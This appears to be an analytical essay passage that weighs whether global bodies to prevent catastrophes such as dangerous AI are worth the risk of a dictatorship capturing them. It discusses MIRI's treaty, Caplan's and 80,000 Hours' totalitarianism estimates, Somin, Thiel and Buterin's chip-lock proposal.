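Weighted voting shows the problem most simply. Suppose a body has ten members and decides by simple majority. With equal votes, any member needs five partners. If one member holds 40 per cent of the votes and the other nine share the rest equally, a small member needs seven partners if it cannot win over the large one, while the large member needs only two. The weighting makes it harder for small members to capture the body without the large member, but easier for the large member to capture it, so the body's safety depends heavily on that country's politics.

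Vetoes and supermajorities slow all decisions, including attempts to correct a problem. Emmons argues that slow change makes it difficult for autocrats to rewrite an organisation's liberal rules. The same slowness protected Hungary's government after it began to dismantle democratic institutions in 2010. In September 2019, a week before EU governments were due to discuss Hungary's conduct, it sent them a 158-page rebuttal. They had no time to check it and held little serious debate.

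A court needs someone outside the organisation to carry out its judgments. European governments carried out the judgments in Yassin Kadi's favour, but José Bustani won only damages, and by then another man had replaced him as head of the chemical weapons inspectorate. To protect the head of an inspectorate, a court would need the power to suspend a dismissal until it had ruled. That would also let a bad director stay in office for months.

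Fixed fees help only if members pay them, and the United States left the WHO without paying its fees. A body could avoid this problem if it were funded by the income from a large endowment, but then its critics could not cut off its funding if a dictatorship took it over. Financial independence is therefore safest when members keep some other way to stop the body.

A narrow mandate may also make an enforcement body easier to negotiate, if Tallberg and Vikberg are right that autocracies fear majority voting less in bodies with a fixed task. But governments can fit political aims into permitted categories, as they do when they accuse exiles of terrorism in requests to Interpol. Narrow limits can also fail when the danger changes, which is why MIRI's treaty lets its officials redraw the boundaries of forbidden research.

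The value of an expiry date depends on how often the power must be renewed. Suppose a useful power has a 95 per cent chance of winning each renewal vote, and a captured one has a 50 per cent chance. With a vote every year, the captured power would almost certainly lapse within 20 years, but the useful one would have only a 36 per cent chance of lasting that long. With a vote every five years, the useful power's chance rises to 81 per cent, while the captured power's is still only about 6 per cent. However, a captor could then keep the power for up to five years before the first vote. The 95 and 50 per cent figures are guesses, and a captor who could threaten the voters would do much better than 50 per cent.

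A right to leave can likewise help a captor. If a government and its allies have 45 of 100 votes, they lack a majority, but if 11 of their opponents leave in protest, they have a majority of the remaining 89. Departures hurt a captor most when the departing members take something essential with them, such as money or chip factories. MIRI's treaty would remove much of that leverage, because it would require departing members to give up or disable their large chip clusters and chip-making equipment.

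Leaving enforcement to members is probably the best protection against lock-in, because anyone who seizes the headquarters gains no control of police, banks or ports. It is also the main reason existing bodies enforce their rules unevenly. A designer who wants stronger enforcement has to give up some of this protection.

### Where the historical comparison fails

No past global body has held a monopoly on force or a technology that could defeat every rival. When someone misused one of these bodies, other governments still had their own soldiers, courts and money. A joint AGI project might make their armies useless. The partial recoveries in the table are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if someone captured such a project.

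Past remedies could take years and still work. Kadi spent eleven years on the blacklist, and Germany controlled the police commission for seven. These delays were terrible for some people, but they did not make capture permanent. But under MIRI's draft, an emergency change could in theory allow a huge training run to finish before the council had to vote.

People threatened by a captured body could usually find refuge in a state outside its control, because that state's government could decide to let them in. Such refuge was never reliable. Many Jews who tried to escape the Nazis could not find a country that would admit them, and Idris Hasan was jailed in Morocco after fleeing Turkey.

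Regional organisations of dictatorships already make it harder for exiles to find refuge. *Stabilizing Authoritarian Rule* (Cottiero and Haggard, 2022) studied the 29 most authoritarian ones and found that 83 per cent had arrangements for police cooperation, compared with 54 per cent of a wider group of regional organisations with authoritarian members. These percentages partly reflect what treaties provide for, so they do not show how often police hand anyone over. The paper also cites a Freedom House report on 608 attempts by 31 governments to silence exiles in 79 countries. An exile from Central Asia or the Gulf can often escape regional police cooperation by going further away, but a captured world body could remove that option.

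Cottiero and Haggard also tracked authoritarian governments from 1951 to 2010 and found that those in more authoritarian organisations tended to become more repressive. Governments already planning to tighten their rule may have been more likely to join. The statistical model is designed to correct for this but cannot rule it out. If the organisations did contribute to the repression, a world body run by dictatorships might help its members stay in power as well as hunt their opponents.

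National governments are a closer precedent than international organisations in one respect, because most of them control the main armed forces on their territory. Their record of resisting capture is worse. Hitler became chancellor of Germany legally in January 1933, and by August 1934 he had banned all other parties, taken over the president's powers and made soldiers swear loyalty to him personally. The constitution, the courts and the state governments did not stop him. A global body would have one protection that Germany lacked, since its officials and soldiers would come from many countries and some might refuse to serve a foreign dictator, but that protection would shrink as machines took over their work.

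## How the trade-off can be weighed

A global enforcement body might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also help a dictator to rule the world for good. Writing the comparison as an inequality shows what people have to believe to support such a body. It is worth creating if

p · r · C > q · D + K

where:

- p is the chance of the catastrophe if nobody creates the body
- r is the share of that chance the body removes
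- C is the loss if the catastrophe happens
- q is the chance of lasting capture that the body adds
- D is the loss from lasting capture
- K is every other cost, such as money, lost privacy and useful research that the rules prevent.

The quantity q is the chance that someone gains lasting control over the world if the body exists, minus the chance that someone does so if it doesn't. A dictatorship might use advanced AI to defeat its rivals without any help from an international organisation. The body does not add that risk and might even reduce it. If the chance of a permanent world dictatorship is 4 per cent without a body that limits military AI and 3 per cent with one, then q is minus 1 percentage point, and the fear of tyranny becomes a reason to create the body. MIRI makes this claim for its treaty to halt superintelligence.

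### A worked example

The table compares three possible bodies. One can only inspect, one can also call on its members to impose sanctions, and one has a central force of its own. The values of r and q are invented. Two assumptions keep the arithmetic simple: lasting capture would be exactly as bad as the catastrophe (C = D), and there are no other costs (K = 0). The net gain is then the fall in the total chance of disaster, in percentage points.

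| Body | r | q | Net gain if p is 10% | Net gain if p is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection only | 20% | 0.2% | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| Sanctions by members | 40% | 1% | 3 | 11 |
| Central force | 60% | 6% | 0 | 12 |

If p is 30 per cent, the central force removes 60 per cent of that, or 18 percentage points, and adds 6 points of capture risk, for a net reduction of 12 points.

Comparing the central force only with having no body overstates its value. The force is better than no body once p is above 10 per cent, but better than sanctions only once p is above 25 per cent. Even at 30 per cent, moving from sanctions to force lowers the risk of catastrophe by another 6 percentage points but raises the risk of capture by 5, a net gain of 1 point. Supporters of a strong body therefore need to show that a weaker one would not achieve most of the same reduction in catastrophe risk.

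The answer also depends on how bad capture would be. Some people think permanent tyranny would be less bad than extinction, because people would still be alive. If tyranny were half as bad as extinction, force would beat sanctions once p passed 12.5 per cent. If it were twice as bad, p would have to pass 50 per cent.

Leaving out the other costs is reasonable for inspections. If the catastrophe is human extinction, a gain of 1.8 points is worth as much as saving nearly 150 million people alive today, which far outweighs the cost of any inspectorate. Leaving them out is less reasonable for a ban on a useful technology. About 60 million people die every year, so a ban that delayed important medical advances by several years could make K very large.

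### How the risk adds up

If the chance of capture is 0.1 per cent a year, the cumulative chance is about 1 per cent over 10 years and 9.5 per cent over 100.

Ilya Somin, the law professor who wrote the Cato Institute essay against world government, makes a similar calculation. He imagines a democratic world government with a 1 per cent chance of falling to dictatorship each year. The chance that it falls within a century is 63 per cent. Somin gives the figure as 37 per cent, which is the chance that it survives (0.99 to the power of 100), so his argument is stronger than he realised.

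The risk of catastrophe also adds up over time. If both risks continue at a steady rate for as long as the body exists, its lifespan makes little difference to which side of the inequality is larger. Lifespan matters most when the body outlasts the danger. Suppose a new kind of pathogen is a threat for ten years, until effective vaccines are available, with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over that decade. A body that relies on sanctions removes 40 per cent of this risk, a benefit of 4 points. If the body closes after ten years, the capture risk subtracts 1 point, and the body was worth having. If it continues for a century, the capture risk subtracts 9.5 points, and the world would have been better off without it.

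An expiry date can therefore decide whether the body is worth creating, but only if governments keep to it. They may renew a power out of habit or because officials warn them of a new danger. In this example, the body is worth creating only if it has at least a 65 per cent chance of closing on time.

### Estimates of lasting totalitarianism

Bryan Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. He calls this a guess, and it depends heavily on his suspicion that past totalitarian regimes were short-lived because of bad luck.

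Caplan's conditional estimates, which 80,000 Hours quotes, are more useful for judging enforcement bodies than his overall estimate of 5 per cent. He puts the risk at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall over the next thousand years, and at 25 per cent if it falls to one. These figures are consistent with his overall estimate only if he thinks there is at least a 20 per cent chance that the number will fall. If genetic screening for personality became cheap and accurate, his estimate would be 3 per cent where parents were free to choose and 10 per cent where governments regulated the choice heavily.

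The 25 per cent estimate overstates the danger of a union that countries join freely, because it includes the case in which a totalitarian state conquers all the others. The 250-fold gap between 0.1 and 25 per cent therefore exaggerates how much more dangerous such a union would be than a divided world. The 0.1 per cent estimate is reassuring about most enforcement bodies, because inspections and sanctions leave countries independent. It is less reassuring about a body that disarms its members, since they might remain independent only in name.

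80,000 Hours roughly estimates a 0.3 per cent chance that someone will secure permanent rule in the next century. It multiplies a 25 per cent chance that technology, particularly AI, will make permanent rule possible, a 25 per cent chance that somebody then tries to achieve it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds. The chance of success is low because the ruler would have to solve hard technical problems, defeat the resistance of other countries and foresee every later change that might threaten the regime.

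Caplan's estimate covers ten times as long as the other, so the two are closer than they look. Spread evenly, 5 per cent over a thousand years is about 0.5 per cent a century. An earlier version of the 80,000 Hours profile called the risk "much lower" than Caplan's estimate because most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would not last forever, but his estimate only required a regime to last a thousand years.

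Agreement between two guesses is weak evidence, especially as 80,000 Hours had read Caplan. The 80,000 Hours estimate is also very sensitive to its three inputs. Doubling them all gives 2.5 per cent and halving them gives 0.04 per cent, and nobody has data that would rule out either. The estimate also depends partly on how people react to the risk, since 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist because the outcome would be so terrible.

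Neither figure can replace q in the inequality, because q is the risk that a new body would add, and both figures estimate the total risk from every source, including a single country that conquers the rest. If a new body tripled the 80,000 Hours figure from 0.3 to 0.9 per cent, q would be 0.6 per cent. If it made conquest harder, q might be negative. Somin's guess is closer to the estimate needed for the test because it is conditional on a world government, but he says only that the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two of its creation is "far less than 50%", which could mean 1 per cent or 30 per cent.

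### When a mistake cannot be undone

Whether a captured body would be as bad as extinction depends largely on whether people could recover from it. The philosopher Toby Ord, in a passage quoted by 80,000 Hours, counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe if it destroys almost all of humanity's potential, even if the regime eventually ends. If people keep all their chances of success once it is over, he calls it a "dark age". Germany's control of the police commission was reversible in this sense, though not for the people who died under Nazi rule. The test would be better if it counted recoverable and unrecoverable capture separately, with a much larger D for unrecoverable capture.

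Some people would treat permanent tyranny as infinitely bad, so that no benefit could justify any chance of it. The same reasoning would apply to extinction, which is also permanent. If both losses are infinite, multiplying them by their probabilities can't show which risk is worse, and the only sensible comparison left is between the probabilities themselves. The worked example makes that comparison by setting C equal to D.

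Permanence also matters because people may learn more about p later. Suppose p is equally likely to be 10 or 30 per cent and scientists will know which in a few years. Choosing a permanent central force now gives an average gain of 6 points, and permanent sanctions give 7. Starting with sanctions and adding force only if p turns out to be 30 per cent gives 7.5, less whatever harm the delay causes. Starting with force and giving it up if the danger proved small could in theory do equally well, but a body with its own army might refuse to give it up. It therefore makes sense to start with the weaker powers.

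This is a good argument for building up enforcement in steps, but it only works if there is time to do so. If the catastrophe could happen before anyone knows how likely it is, waiting is also an irreversible choice.

We may never know p accurately. Specialists call a situation deeply uncertain when people cannot agree even roughly on the probabilities or on how to work them out. One way to decide in such a situation is to look for the option that would not be a very bad mistake, whatever p turns out to be. In the worked example, sanctions are the best option if p is 10 per cent and only 1 point worse than the best if p is 30 per cent. Central force could be 3 points worse than the best, and inspection alone could be 6.2 points worse.

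Sanctions also do well if the guesses about capture are wrong. If q were three times as large for every body, central force would be 12 points worse than doing nothing at the lower value of p and would gain nothing at the higher one. Sanctions would still gain 1 point at the lower value and 9 at the higher, in each case the best result or within half a point of it. But this depends on which values of p people take seriously. If p might be 80 per cent, the cautious choice would be less obvious, because at that value force would gain 42 points and sanctions only 31.

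### Caplan and Somin against political integration

Caplan opposes merging countries into larger unions, and would rather protect individual liberties and teach people what past totalitarian regimes did. Somin, who supports free trade and open borders and dislikes nationalism, reaches a similar conclusion. He worries that people could not leave a world state and that its voters would know too little to control it. One vote almost never decides an election, so most people have little reason to study politics, and few would follow the problems of a continent they had never visited. Most people in the world also have little experience of democracy. Somin thinks the average political development of the world's population is closer to Germany's in 1933 than to that of the United States today.

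He adds that constitutional limits would probably not hold, because central governments in federations such as the United States, Canada and Australia have gained power over time, particularly in crises. The danger would be worst if the world state had the only nuclear weapons. Since 1945 the fear of retaliation has helped prevent their use, but a tyrant with a monopoly could destroy one rebellious city as a warning to the others.

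Somin accepts that global problems are real but argues that a few large powers can solve them by agreement. The United States, the European Union, China, India and Japan, for example, produce most greenhouse gases. In a small group, each member knows that the arrangement will probably collapse if it does not do its share, so none can expect to do nothing and still benefit. If the members disagree about whether action is worthwhile, Somin thinks the resulting delay may be a good thing.

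This argument is strong against a world state but much weaker against inspections or sanctions. One of Somin's examples of successful voluntary cooperation is the Montreal Protocol, which was backed by the threat of trade bans on countries that did not join. Agreement between large powers also works badly when one of them objects, as the United States did to the charge on ships, or when a small laboratory anywhere could cause the disaster. Somin accepts that world government might be the only solution to some grave danger, but he would want far stronger evidence than its supporters usually offer.

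Caplan's opposition depends heavily on a low estimate of p. The host who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours describes him as fairly sceptical that AI will bring extreme, rapid change or has a meaningful chance of going terribly. In the worked example, if p is only 2 per cent, sanctions do slightly more harm than good and central force leaves the world 4.8 points worse off. Someone who thinks an engineered pandemic or a superintelligence is a much greater danger than Caplan does could accept everything he says about tyranny and still reject his conclusion.

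### Thiel and the politics of fear

The investor Peter Thiel made a religious version of the argument in 2025. In a June interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, he argued that anyone who counts existential risks should also count a totalitarian world state (described in d'Ancona, *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*). According to Lonsdale, in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, Thiel called one-world governance the "default political solution" to all such risks.

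That autumn, Peter Thiel developed the idea in four private lectures in San Francisco. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reports his view that the Antichrist, the great deceiver of Christian prophecy, would come to power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising "peace and safety". Thiel said that Nick Bostrom, Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, help prepare the way for him by arguing for a world government to stop science. This is unfair to Bostrom, who stopped short of recommending such a government.

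The argument works without the theology. In a passage quoted by Arc, Thiel says that people terrified of a world war will want peace on any terms and will not examine those terms closely, so they are more likely to accept an unjust peace. In the test's terms, q (the risk of capture) rises with people's estimate of p (the chance of catastrophe). The worked example treats the two as independent, which may be a serious mistake. If the fear that comes with a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe doubled each body's capture risk, central force would gain only 6 points and sanctions 10, so the stronger body would no longer be the better choice even in a very dangerous world.

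There is some historical support for this mechanism. A few weeks after the September 2001 attacks, the Security Council's committee put Yassin Kadi on its blacklist without a hearing, and the United States passed the Patriot Act, which Thiel blames for making it much harder to hide money from governments. But fear has not reliably led to powerful international bodies. People were terrified of the atomic bomb in 1946, yet governments did not create an atomic authority. After COVID-19 had killed millions, governments adopted a treaty that expressly denies the WHO any power to order lockdowns. Frightened people may be more inclined to give new powers to their own government, a different danger that warnings about world government do little to prevent.

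Thiel partly recognises this. He describes the United States as both the most likely seat of a one-world state and the most likely centre of resistance to it. He offers no plan and tells his listeners they must make their own choices. Douthat suggested to him that Palantir's surveillance technology could be a tool for the Antichrist.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, objects that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's investments. That is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that Thiel is wrong. Lichtenberg's more serious criticism is that nobody can usefully discuss whether a particular rule is well designed if the people who regulate AI or carbon emissions are treated as servants of the Antichrist. Thiel's examples support this criticism, because he includes tax treaties and the machinery of sanctions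 in what he calls an "Antichrist-like system". A tax treaty and a monopoly of nuclear weapons carry very different risks of capture, and anyone judging global bodies has to distinguish between them.

### The case for stronger bodies

People who want stronger global bodies usually think that p is high, as MIRI does. At a p of 90 per cent, central force in the worked example would gain 48 points and sanctions would gain 35. The capture risk of central force would have to rise from 6 per cent to more than 19 per cent before sanctions became the better choice, so the exact size of q would hardly matter.

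Supporters can also argue that refusing to create a body does not guarantee that power stays dispersed. One country might dominate the others by winning an arms race, or governments might build something much worse in a panic after the first disaster. On this view, a well-designed institution would reduce the risks of both tyranny and extinction. The earlier 80,000 Hours profile takes a milder position, concluding that some increase in global cooperation is probably worth the risk. The current profile says that the world may have to accept some danger of intrusive government, and calls for research into which problems need a global body and which individual states can handle.

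A body can use its power badly, so r can be low even when p is high. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* concludes that giving power to a global government would probably increase existential risk overall. If that is right, r is negative, and the body fails the test unless it reduces the risk of tyranny enough to compensate. The essay does not establish this for every danger, but supporters of a strong body still have to show that it would use its power competently.

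Strong bodies are also harder to create. Suppose governments have a 50 per cent chance of agreeing to inspections and a 5 per cent chance of agreeing to a central force. With p at 30 per cent, working for inspections has an expected gain of 2.9 points and working for a central force only 0.6. Inspections would still have a much larger expected gain if p were 90 per cent. These odds are invented too, but governments have accepted inspectors many times and have never given an international body an army of its own, so they are probably more likely to agree to inspections than to a central force.

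### Defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes making catastrophes less likely without giving anyone more power. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls for speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack and do not rely on a central authority. His examples include clean indoor air, vaccines that any modern hospital could make from published instructions, secure software, and tools that help people judge what is true.

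He illustrates the idea with a story set in 2042. A new virus appears, and within a day people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Buildings already filter their air. About 60 per cent of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, which is enough to shrink the outbreak. Nobody orders a lockdown, and two months later the virus is gone. The story relies on equipment that somebody could try to build, though it is not a forecast.

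Defensive technology reduces p, which weakens the case for the most dangerous institutions first. If it lowered p from 30 to 10 per cent, the net gain from central force in the worked example would fall from 12 points to zero, while the net gain from sanctions would still be 3 points. Buterin argues that defensive technology would also make tyranny less likely, because where attack is easy, somebody will sooner or later offer to protect everyone else and then stay in charge permanently. He adds that the danger often comes from central institutions, and cites the WHO's long delay in acknowledging that COVID-19 spreads through the air.

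80,000 Hours considers the approach promising but has doubts because the same tools can serve both sides. Encryption protects dissidents and criminals alike. Good computer security could help a dictatorship hide a dangerous AI project from foreign governments trying to disrupt it. It is also hard to predict who will benefit most from a technology that doesn't exist yet.

The criticism Buterin found most compelling is that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there may be no time to build all these defences, and governments will have to slow the dangerous work down. His first answer is legal liability, with courts making the users of an AI system pay for the harm it does, along with the companies that build it or offer it to the public. He also suggests suing the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a disaster, which would give everyone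 a reason to secure their computers and laboratories. Liability needs no new international body, but he concedes that it does not reach armed forces, which he thinks are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Every industrial AI chip would contain a lock that stopped the chip unless it received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military. The same signatures would work for all chips, so the bodies could not let one country's data centres run while shutting down another's. Ordinary consumer devices would have no lock.

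Even Buterin, a leading advocate of decentralisation, would give three international bodies a veto over most of the world's AI in an emergency. But he designed that power to be much less useful to anyone who captured it than the remote switch in MIRI's proposed treaty. Someone who controlled one of the three bodies could only stop everyone's chips, including their own, whereas MIRI's switch could disable chips in one country and leave the rest running.

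The protection is incomplete. If AI came to do much of the world's work, a captor could threaten to withhold a signature and demand almost anything in return. The threat would be most credible from a government that had secretly made or modified chips to run without the lock, because it could shut down every other large data centre and keep its own running. To prevent this, inspectors would have to find those chips first, and Buterin proposes random inspections. He regards both liability and the weekly signatures as temporary, since he thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years what a supercomputer can do today.
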